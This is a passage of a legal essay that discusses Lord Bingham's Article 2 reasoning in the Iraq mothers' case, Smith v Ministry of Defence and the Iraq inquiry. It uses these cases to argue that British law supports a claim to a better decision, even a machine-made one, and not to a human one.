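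Bingham's first point is correct about risk, and it shows what kind of claim the Convention recognises. Article 2 protects soldiers from being killed needlessly. The mothers wanted the government to have taken proper care in deciding whether to send their sons, and it could have failed to do that even if their sons had been as safe as possible. On the judges' reasoning, the mothers would have had no better case if the prime minister had let a machine decide.

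In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court went further in protecting soldiers' safety. It let families of soldiers killed in Iraq go to trial over inadequate equipment, including lightly armoured Land Rovers, but warned judges to stay away from high policy and decisions made in the heat of battle. Planning software differs from a vehicle, and a court might well treat the choice of a battle plan as beyond its reach. But if either argument could succeed, a mother whose son died because the general ignored a safer plan would have a stronger case than a mother who objected that a machine had made the plan. British law would then support a claim to a better decision, as Aziz Huq does, and not to a human one.

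Gordon Brown's government announced the Iraq inquiry in June 2009, fourteen months after the judgment, and the inquiry's report included much of what the mothers had wanted to know about the legal advice. The government chose to hold the inquiry, although the judges had ruled that it had no duty to the families to do so.
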